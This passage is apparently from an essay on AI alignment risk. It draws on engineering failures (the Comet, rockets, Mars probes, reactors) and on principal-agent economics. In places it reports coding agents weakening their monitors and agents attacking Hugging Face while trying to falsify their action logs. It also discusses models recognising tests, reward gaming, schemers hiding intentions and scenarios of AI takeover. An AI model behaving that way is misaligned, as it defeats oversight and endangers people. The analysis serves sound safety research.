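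The failures came about 30 years apart, perhaps because by then a new generation of engineers had forgotten why the old rules existed. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion, and it has not worked well as a forecast. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about design failures, speculated in American Scientist that a dramatic failure might come around 2000. *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, from the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute, reported that he had predicted the catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge.

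No cable-stayed bridge fitted the forecast. Petroski instead counted two footbridges that swayed under pedestrians in 1999 and 2000. When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range", but he later excluded that collapse because undersized steel plates had caused it. A pattern this flexible is hard to disprove, and five dates chosen from 143 accidents are weak evidence for a cycle.

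The explanation for the bridge failures is better supported than their timing, and it applies to AI. The ability to recognise a test could be a factor of this kind, negligible in small models but important enough in a larger one to make its test results worthless. A long run of successful models would not rule this out, because with bridges, each success at Roebling's standard of stiffness made later designers more confident about leaving the stiffening out.

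### Fatal accidents per million flights

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 0.09, about one four-hundredth of the 1959 level.

The latest fatal accident rate depends on which accidents are counted. Airbus leaves out Air India 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes that crash and also counts turboprops. It reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* quotes a UN figure of 0.11. The rate also varies a lot from year to year.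 IATA's five-year average is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that from 1959 to 2025, jets made 998 million departures and had 645 fatal accidents, which killed about 31,700 people, including those on the ground.

Airbus credits much of the improvement to technology. It gives ten-year average rates of 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights for the first generation of jets, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The first two averages come from earlier decades, when training and regulation were also worse. The last two cover the same ten years, so they are easier to compare, although safer airlines may fly more of the newer jets. Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation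 flights.

Aviation's rate of about 0.1 per million is the failure rate that remains after the industry has had 645 fatal accidents to learn from. The first very capable AI would be a new technology, so aviation's 1959 rate is a better guide to its likely failure rate. Even that rate came after the industry had learned from an earlier jet, the de Havilland Comet.

### The Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner, carried its first paying passengers on 2 May 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners, so the difference between the air pressure inside and outside its cabin was about 50% greater than usual. Each flight stretched the cabin and then relaxed it, and repeated stretching can crack metal through fatigue.

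De Havilland knew it was going beyond existing experience. The rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without lasting damage, and the company tested to twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company, its regulator and other experts believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

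Exactly a year after the Comet's first passenger flight, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. Investigators blamed the storm or the pilot's handling. In January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The airline grounded the fleet while de Havilland modified every part it could imagine having caused the crash. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that the suspected causes included fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin.

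The Comets returned to service on 23 March, before anyone knew why the aircraft had crashed. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. By then the fleet had flown almost 25,000 hours, with about one break-up for every 8,000 hours. This time the authorities withdrew permission to fly.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after another 1,830 simulated flights the cabin split at the corner of a squarish window. Calculations had put the average stress near the corners at less than half the metal's strength, but new measurements showed that the peak stress was far higher. The investigators then used a model to work out where other pieces of the Elba aircraft might have fallen. Salvage crews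 searched there and within hours recovered a section of the cabin roof with clear signs of fatigue around its windows.

In 1953 de Havilland's test cabin went through 16,000 cycles of pressure before it failed, but the Elba aircraft broke up after only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900. The test cabin lasted longer because the company had already used it for the earlier test at double pressure, which stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The cabins that carried passengers had never had this treatment, so the strength test had made the later fatigue test misleading.

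AI developers would make a similar mistake if they trained a model until it passed a set of safety tests and then used similar tests to predict how it would behave once deployed.

The public inquiry opened in October 1954. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer began with a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. De Havilland, the airline and the regulator all took part, and the court kept a transcript of the evidence. In February 1955 the minister told Parliament that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft but that the court could not be certain about the Naples aircraft (Hansard, 1955).

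In July 1956 new British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. A redesigned Comet returned to airline service in 1958. By then other manufacturers were designing cabins with alternative load paths and ways of stopping cracks.

### Whether AI developers can learn this way

The Comet investigation shows how a field learns from failure. People notice a failure, society survives it, investigators publish the cause, and a new rule changes the next design. AI development has some parts of this process.

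A burst boiler is obvious, and so are some AI failures. For example, OpenAI noticed within a day when two coding agents weakened their monitors. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, so a developer might not know that a serious failure had happened.

Society survived every boiler explosion, partly because one explosion could kill only the people nearby. It has also survived every AI failure so far, but copies of an AI model can run in many places at once with the same faults. The damage from an AI failure therefore has no comparable limit, and some failures could end the attempt to make AI safe.

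Public investigation is less developed for AI than for aviation. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings, but it did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. No treaty requires an investigation after an AI accident, and outsiders largely depend on what companies agree to show them. Even a treaty does not guarantee reports. IATA found that states had met their obligations for only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The regional figures ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States.

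Binding rules are the weakest part. Some governments have passed AI laws, but none of those laws includes an alignment test as definite as the boiler test of 1852 or the cabin test of 1956, because nobody yet knows what such a test should measure. A rule that only requires companies to check their models for misalignment could achieve as little as the boiler law of 1838.

Learning from failures can also be too slow. The new rule came two and a half years after the Elba crash, and the Act of 1852 came 16 years after the Franklin Institute's experiments ended. AI companies now release new models every few months. When OpenAI removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins, its next model was already in training. Even an investigation as good as the Comet inquiry could produce its rule several generations of models too late. The Comet's return to service shows the danger of continuing to use a system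 in the meantime. Boeing's 737 MAX also kept flying after its first fatal crash, until a second one less than five months later.

### If alignment is only as hard as the steam engine

Chris Olah puts the steam engine near the easy end of his scale of difficulty. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks developers can meet the challenge if they only have to train away behaviour problems that are easy to detect. A pessimist can accept that alignment is this easy and still expect disaster, because steam engineers could recover from their mistakes and AI developers might not be able to.

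Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot could draw on 70 years of experience with steam pumps, but pumps do not need brakes. His vehicle had none, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Brakes are fairly easy to invent, but that would not have mattered if the first mistake of this kind had killed everyone.

In the AI version of this argument, a company aligns a model that is almost capable enough to be dangerous by finding and correcting its faults, then builds a much stronger one. The same methods fail on the new model. A little more work would fix the problem, but the model can pass the tests and escape before the developers do that work. Alternatively, the company knows what to do but skips it because a competitor is close behind.

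Critics object that this changes the meaning of "easy". They say that if alignment were like the steam engine, developers could correct their mistakes, or their methods would also work on stronger models. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a problem may take little total effort to solve and still be unlikely to be solved on the first critical try. The critics also point out that AI development is more gradual than the step from a pump to a vehicle, because developers build many similar models before each larger one.

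Whether disaster is likely or only possible depends on the risk at each step. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5% chance of a serious fault that existing methods miss, and one in ten such faults is beyond repair. The chance of an irreparable failure is then 0.5% per generation, and 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, over ten generations. For the ten-generation chance to reach 50%, the risk per generation would have to be about 6.7%. We can't learn which figure is closer from the history of the steam engine, because people were able to keep building boilers after every explosion.

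Optimists can reply that AI failures so far have been small and that people have studied them. This is broadly true of the goblins, the attack on Hugging Face and the coding agents that weakened their monitors, and it is an advantage over the early steamboats. How much it helps depends on whether small failures give warning of large ones. The movement of earlier bridges gave such warning before the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but the bridge's designer did not act on it. According to the FAA, the Comet had no comparable precursors because it was the first aircraft of its kind.

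Developers could test whether milder failures come before serious ones by recording, for each serious fault in a new model, whether weaker models had shown a milder form of it and whether anyone had noticed at the time. If most serious faults had appeared earlier in a milder form, developers would have more reason to trust small failures as a warning. The test could still miss a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to get away with misbehaving.

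## First attempts that cannot be repaired

Boiler makers and aircraft designers could build a better machine after a disaster. People who launch rockets and space probes can also improve the next one, but they usually cannot repair one they have already launched. Their records are the nearest thing to statistics on how often a complicated machine works the first time it has to.

### New rockets

The launch database behind Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* covers new orbital rockets since 2010. It shows that 18 of 40 maiden flights failed (45%), as did 7 of 26 second flights (27%) and 1 of 18 third flights (6%). Part of that improvement comes from rockets dropping out of the count, such as Terran 1, which failed once and never flew again.

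In the NASA paper *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found only 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new rockets, about 10%. They counted only American rockets from developers that already had at least five successful launches, and they treated an existing rocket with a new engine or a different set of boosters as new. Slingshot's list includes companies that had never reached orbit, and the first orbital rockets of five of them (Electron, Firefly Alpha, LauncherOne, RS-1 and Terran 1) all failed on their maiden flights. The five new models of China's long-running Long March series all succeeded.

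Neither figure measures how well a team can do when it has to succeed. Some rocket companies accept early explosions as a quick way to learn, so 45% probably overstates the failure rate of equally inexperienced engineers whose first rocket had to work.

Cross and Vesely also estimate the chance that an imaginary two-stage rocket fails on its first flight. They start with how often each kind of part failed on early flights. Upper-stage engines failed three times in 148 uses, or 2.03%. The rocket has two of them, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.0203)², or about 4%. Combining all the parts in this way gives a 13.4% chance that the first flight fails. If the boosters, the upper-stage engines and much of the steering are already proven on other rockets, the estimate falls to about 9%.

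The two researchers estimate that a new rocket's risk of failure is 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. Their figures match a calculation that gives the historical average about as much weight as one flight, so a single success nearly halves the estimated risk, from 13.4% to 7%. That drop may be too large, since the researchers had pooled first and second flights because their records looked alike.

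Engineers have usually predicted far fewer early failures than occurred. Their risk models typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed most of its design errors, installation mistakes and faults that appear only when the whole system runs together. Cross and Vesely report that an average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it will be once mature. They combine the two rates in a formula:

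p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the failure rate of a mature design, pₑ is the rate for a wholly new one, and f is the share of the early risk that experience has not yet removed. f falls from 1 for a wholly new design to 0 for a mature one. An AI developer who assumes that a much stronger model will fail as rarely as a well-tested current one is setting f to 0.

### Missions to Mars

Seven national or regional space programmes have sent spacecraft to Mars, and four of them (the Soviet, American, Japanese and Chinese) lost their first one. China's was aboard a Russian probe that never left Earth orbit. Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates each put an orbiter around Mars at the first attempt.

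Experience helped NASA reach Mars, but unevenly. It landed both of its Viking probes in 1976, then lost three of the five missions it sent in the 1990s. All nine missions it launched between 2001 and 2020 worked. But by the exact version of the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after nine straight successes is 28%, so this run does not prove that reaching Mars has become routine.

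In August 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, oxidiser had seeped past valves during the 11-month flight and reacted with fuel in the pipes when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks. The design borrowed heavily from Earth-orbiting satellites, which normally pressurise their tanks soon after launch. Investigators criticised NASA for relying too much on those earlier designs for such a different mission.

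The case suggests a limit to the credit Cross and Vesely give for proven parts. A valve that has worked on many satellites deserves credit for similar flights, but less for a flight that exposes it to oxidiser for 11 months.

In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander new software to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that the ability to send updates had not made the lander repairable, because an update could break the equipment that received the next one. Similarly, a plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI can work only if the misbehaviour has not disabled the controls that developers would use.

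But Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. The lander operated for more than six years on a mission planned for 90 days.

### First tries that worked

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, a pile of uranium and graphite. In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The reaction grows if k, the ratio of splits in one round to splits in the round before, is above 1. Fermi's team had already built about 30 smaller piles to measure how the materials behaved. As they stacked this one, they counted neutrons and calculated at which layer k would reach 1. They also had control rods that could absorb neutrons and stop the reaction.

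The pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its power doubled about every two minutes. The power grew this slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds. If k had risen above about 1.0065, the reaction could have grown without the late neutrons, much too fast for anyone to respond. The safe range was narrow, but Fermi knew where it ended and could measure how close he was.

Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, may be the clearest case of people using theory to get a first critical try right. The test succeeded in July 1945, although the scientists' bets on the bomb's power had ranged from a dud to 45,000 tons of TNT. If it had fizzled, they could have built another. But in 1942 Edward Teller had raised a danger they could not have recovered from, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that the reaction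 would die out because the burning gas would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it.

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, had to unfold itself on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could reach it. NASA identified 344 places where a single failure could end the mission. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, Webb would have had a 71% chance of success. For a 95% chance, each would have needed a failure chance below about 1 in 6,700. Webb worked, but it cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than first planned. Some of the delay came from faults that tests exposed, including tears in the sunshield and fasteners that shook loose.

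These teams had theories that predicted how their machines would behave, and they could test many of the parts in conditions close to the real ones. They also either delayed when tests exposed a problem or could stop the reaction partway. Yudkowsky similarly argues that good engineers succeed at unforgiving projects partly because they refuse the ones where science gives no clear reason to expect success. He thinks they would refuse to use today's methods to build superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task.

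Good theory can still leave something out. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but it produced 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for the explosion. Fallout injured people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

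Many of the same scientists, or their close colleagues, had correctly judged that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere. They only had to show that the reaction would fall short, which is easier than predicting a yield. But a process missing from the theory could have made either calculation wrong. An alignment argument that leaves a wide margin deserves more trust than one that needs an exact prediction, provided there is reason to think it leaves out nothing important.

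These successes are famous partly because they worked, so we cannot use them to estimate a success rate. They show that the chance of success on a first try varies across engineering, and that people can raise it at considerable expense when they understand the conditions.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises the comparisons they use to show how hard the problem is:

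- Space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch.
- Nuclear reactors, where a reaction can feed on itself faster than people can respond, and where the margin for error may be narrow.
- Computer security, where defences must hold against rare inputs that an intelligent attacker might find. In the case of AI, the attacker might be the system itself.

The record of space probes supports the claim that first attempts often fail, but not that they almost always do. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also points out that a space agency can pay for another try. Being able to try again makes a probe's failure less serious than losing control of a superintelligence, but it doesn't make probes fail less often.

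The reactor comparison mainly shows the value of measurement. As Adler notes, nuclear scientists know the exact value of k at which a reaction grows out of control, but nobody knows at what point an AI becomes immensely dangerous. Chernobyl is a weaker example of a failed first try, because the reactor that exploded in 1986 had already run for more than two years. In 1983, tests at another reactor of the same type had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power. The operators' superiors had this warning but did not fix the design in time.

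If a misaligned AI searches for ways around its safeguards, security is the book's strongest comparison. Even so, about half of the 2017 cryptographic designs had no known break six years later.

The book argues that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the alignment has to hold afterwards, when nobody would be left to correct a failure. This central argument does not depend on any one of these fields. The book's online supplement, quoted in the discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still stop him, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

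### Which attempt is the critical one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that almost anything can count as a first critical try. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one if the bottle might contain poison, but people don't worry about it because poison is so unlikely. The possibility of an irreversible failure is a reason for alarm only if the failure has a reasonable chance of happening.

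Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the first time AIs could disempower all of humanity if they tried. He separates several ways this could come about:

- One AI could succeed alone.
- Several AIs could succeed by coordinating.
- Several AIs could succeed without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short time.
- The same could happen over a longer period, though people would have more time to notice and respond.

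He thinks preventing the first situation altogether is plausible and worthwhile, for instance by keeping power widely distributed and defences strong. The second is harder to prevent. If people need other AIs to help restrain one very capable AI, then all those AIs together may be able to overpower people. Cutting off communication between AIs might stop them from coordinating, but it wouldn't stop a war or disaster from giving many of them the same opportunity at once.

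On this account, a laboratory may not know when its critical try happens. An AI's power also comes in degrees. An AI with a 10% chance of success might attempt a takeover because it expects a stronger AI to replace it. The attempt would probably fail, and people could learn from it.

There may also be many critical tries. Suppose the risk of disaster on the nth try is 10% divided by n, so 10% on the first, 5% on the second and 3.3% on the third. The overall risk reaches about 41% after 100 tries and keeps rising towards 100%. If the risk on the nth try were instead 10% divided by n², the overall risk would never exceed about 16%. A good result on the first critical try is therefore enough only if the risk then falls quickly or people stop making such attempts.

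Some developers hope to need only one critical try. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes one such scenario, in which people align a human-level AI and it solves the remaining problems. The critical try would then be the decision to trust that AI with the work. The AI would be less capable than a superintelligence, which should help, but people might find it hard to check its solutions.

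### How much learning carries over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must succeed on the first critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often blurs this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a lot. For example, they can study deception before an AI is good at it. He also argued that nothing about current training requires a "drastic" jump from low to high intelligence.

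He also thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies that he ever dismissed experiments. Mars Observer's builders had learned from earlier probes, tested their equipment and knew the relevant physics, but they still lost the spacecraft because, he argues, they had not learned enough. Some of his defenders accused critics such as Christiano of mistaking his claim that people can't learn enough before the first attempt for a claim that they can't learn anything.

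Critics replied that historical analogies can show that a problem might be very hard, but not how much knowledge transfers from weaker AIs to stronger ones, which they considered the important quantity. Another reader pointed out that war gives both sides only one chance and one of them often wins, so having only one chance does not by itself make success unlikely.

This is a disagreement about f, the share of early risk that experience has not removed. In rocketry, if a wholly new design fails 45% of the time and a mature one fails once in 75 flights, the chance of failure is about 6% with f = 0.1, 23% with f = 0.5 and 41% with f = 0.9. Two people could agree on both failure rates and that failure is final, yet reach estimates that differ sevenfold because they disagree about f.

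Those who expect f to be small stress that AI development is gradual. One participant in the discussion of the book replied that there would be many generations of Bob, each with a little more responsibility. Bob might start with an intern's tasks and eventually run a town, then a province. If he had bad intentions, he would have to hide them perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at other things. The participant expected failures to grow visibly before any could kill everyone. Kraus also questions the book's claim that there is a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are not.

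The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 fit this prediction so far. But the agents were weaker than the systems at issue, so we can't conclude from these incidents that a more capable AI would reveal itself in the same way.

People who expect f to be large reply that Bob's incentives still change even if progress is gradual. He may have no reason to seize power until he can keep it. Developers could correct every failure they see and still miss one that appears only when an AI has a real opportunity to seize power.

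It seems best to treat these as two separate gaps. One is between a weaker model and a stronger one. Developers could measure how well knowledge carries over from the weaker model to the stronger one by predicting an alignment method's failure rate on the next model, applying the method unchanged, and comparing the actual rate with the prediction. A long run of accurate predictions would favour a small f for the technical problems that come with greater capability.

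The other gap is between an AI that cannot take over and one that can. Developers could try to convince a model that it has a chance to take over, but a strong model might recognise the deception. The book's supplement says that such simulations are possible, but that their results would depend on an untested theory of how the AI thinks. Webb's engineers could tell how closely their test chamber resembled space because they knew how cold and empty space was. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a staged opportunity looks real to the AI.

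## Firms and other institutions that delegate to agents

Nobody has yet given an AI a real opportunity to seize power, but people have always had to trust one another with power. Shareholders let executives run their companies, and governments let generals command their armies. Economists call the person or group that delegates a task the principal, and the one that carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. Developers are in a similar position when they hand work to an AI, so principals' past losses might suggest how much harm an imperfectly aligned AI would do.

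### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Suppose a woman owns a shop and hires a manager to run it. The shop makes $100,000 in profit in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80% if the manager works hard and 40% if he coasts. He would work hard for $10,000 on top of his basic salary, which we can ignore.

If the owner could watch the manager, she would pay him $10,000 to work hard and expect to keep 0.8 × $100,000 − $10,000 = $70,000. But she lives abroad and sees only the profit, and even a hard-working manager can have a bad year. She therefore offers a bonus for a good year. Working hard raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25,000 for that extra chance to be worth $10,000 to him. She pays it 80% of the time, at an average cost of $20,000, and keeps $60,000 on average.

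Because she cannot see the manager's effort, she pays him $10,000 more than the work itself requires. This extra pay is called an agency rent. Hiring a rival who offered to accept a smaller bonus would not help her, because the smaller bonus would give him no reason to work hard.

A worse measure costs her more. Suppose she has to pay the bonus before she knows the profit, so she bases it on a sales target that the manager hits 80% of the time if he works hard and 60% if he coasts. The bonus must now be $50,000, which costs her $40,000 on average and leaves her with $40,000. She would make the same amount by paying no bonus and letting him coast.

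One arrangement removes the loss. The manager pays the owner $70,000 at the start of the year and keeps whatever the shop makes. If he works hard, he breaks even on average after counting the cost of his effort, and if he coasts, he loses $30,000. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that this arrangement, "selling the firm to the agent," works if the agent has enough money and does not mind the risk. They say the equivalent for an AI would be to give it people's true values as its goal. That would work, but it assumes the alignment problem has already been solved.

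### Rewarding only part of a job

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable parts can draw effort away from the rest. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though it could easily tie pay to scores.

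Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between test practice and problem-solving, and what pupils learn is proportional to the product of the two. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while nine hours of practice and one of problem-solving give 9 × 1 = 9. If test scores are proportional to practice hours alone, moving from the first split to the second raises scores by 80% and reduces learning by 64%.

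*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment covering more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 call-centre workers. Workers were more productive when paid according to their performance relative to one another than when paid a fixed wage, but they also cheated and sabotaged their co-workers. AI models that game their reward do something similar. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less precisely than they could, because they have no reliable way to reward consideration for other drivers.

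### What contracts leave out

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can think of every situation, writing everything down costs too much, or a court could not check what happened. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

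Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with an AI's reward, which also cannot cover everything. In their example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract did not mention it. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms in effect add the missing terms to her contract.

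To do the same, an AI would have to predict which actions people would condemn and count their condemnation as a reason against acting. Language models have become much better at predicting condemnation since 2018, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that they do not always give it enough weight.

### How much firms lose

Fraud is the easiest agency loss to quantify, but much of it stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the hidden part. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, which soon brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. If these firms had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud that came to light among them would normally have stayed hidden.

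The researchers estimate that only a third of frauds normally come to light, so they divide the rate of detected fraud by one third. If 3% of firms are caught committing fraud, for example, about 9% commit it. They estimate that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% range of 7% to 14%. A detected fraud costs 25% of a company's share value and an undetected one 11%, so the average fraud costs about 16%. With 10% of firms involved, the estimated loss is 1.6% of total share value a year, or $830 billion in 2021.

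These are alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, and the data come mostly from around 2000. The researchers consider their estimate conservative, because even close scrutiny would have missed some frauds. The estimate would be too high if Arthur Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other firms, but earlier studies found no sign of this.

Fraud examiners surveyed for the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. This figure is professional opinion, not a measurement, and it cannot be compared directly with the 1.6%, which is a share of company value.

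The survey's 2,402 cases are more informative, although each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Firms therefore depend heavily on employees to report fraud by their colleagues. Copies of one AI model might be less likely to report each other, since whatever led one copy to cheat could lead the others to cheat or keep quiet.

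Some people don't cheat even when they can. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002) with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned potential donors. When the company monitored them less, some cheated much more, but many did not change their behaviour. A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab adds that those who took advantage tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. Contracts and monitoring therefore explain only part of why firms' losses are so small. Firms also benefit from being able to hire fairly honest people, and AI developers cannot assume that their systems will be similarly honest.

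### Whether cleverer agents cost more

Some researchers think that what economists know about agents applies well to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats agency law and economic theory as robust frameworks for handling the risks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several kinds of AI scheming under other names. The main dispute is whether losses stay modest when the agent is far more capable than the principal.

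Paul Christiano described a scenario in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police. These goals gradually diverge from what people want, some systems seek influence for themselves, and people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* (2019) that economists' large literature on agency does not support such an outcome.

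Hanson finds it plausible that agency losses grow in proportion to how much the agent does. A principal who loses 5% of an output of 100 keeps 95. If a more capable agent produces 1,000 and she still loses 5%, she loses ten times as much but keeps 950. Economists have found that agency problems are harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest.

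He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable people to choose from.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra used a hiring example to explain why alignment might be hard. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult as its chief executive. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help the child. Others are "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "schemers" who want the company's wealth for themselves. The child can judge them only by interviews and work trials, and all three types may do well in them. If one applicant in ten is a saint and everyone passes, the child has a one in ten chance of hiring a saint, however many trials there are.

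Hanson and Cotra could each be right about the child in their own example. Greater ability makes a saint more useful but a schemer more dangerous, so whether the child gains from abler applicants depends on what share of them are saints. People already disagree about that share in the case of AI.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson checked Hanson's claim about the literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk* (2020). After a long search and conversations with specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The disasters that worry AI researchers often involve an action that nobody foresaw, which these models exclude by assumption. Carlier and Davidson add that a small change in a model's assumptions can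 change its result.

They also think that Christiano's scenario does not require unusually large agency losses. AIs could earn ordinary rents for years and later use their gains against people. For example, if an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, economists would not count the death as an agency rent.

Someone replying to the essay pointed out that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If this unawareness explained many actual losses, economists would have had good reason to model it. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, made a broader point in Hanson's favour, that people have relied on more and more measurable targets since the industrial revolution while life has generally improved.

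Carlier and Davidson seem right that the models cannot settle the question, and the fraud data cannot settle it either. In the examiners' survey, the median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000, compared with $50,000 for other employees. But executives also control more money, so the difference is compatible with Hanson's view that losses grow in proportion. The data also include no one who was as much more capable than their principals as a superintelligence would be.

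### When the agent can take over

The modest losses in economists' models also depend on someone enforcing the contract. Stuart Armstrong raised this objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, arguing that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would promptly stop using AIs if contracts with them couldn't be enforced. That is reassuring only if people discover the enforcement problem while they can still stop using the AIs.

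Armies are a better comparison here than firms, because the agent often has the means to overthrow the principal. In August 1973 President Salvador Allende of Chile appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army, believing he was loyal. Less than three weeks later Pinochet helped overthrow him. Pinochet's earlier obedience was poor evidence of loyalty, because he had never had such a good opportunity to rebel. No contract could have protected Allende, since the soldiers who might have enforced it took their orders from Pinochet.

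The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded, or between three and four a year. Most governments therefore survive most years, even though many of their armies could remove them. A general needs other officers to join a coup, and they may go to prison or die if it fails. Rulers exploit this by dividing their forces among rival commanders, though doing so can make the army worse at fighting.

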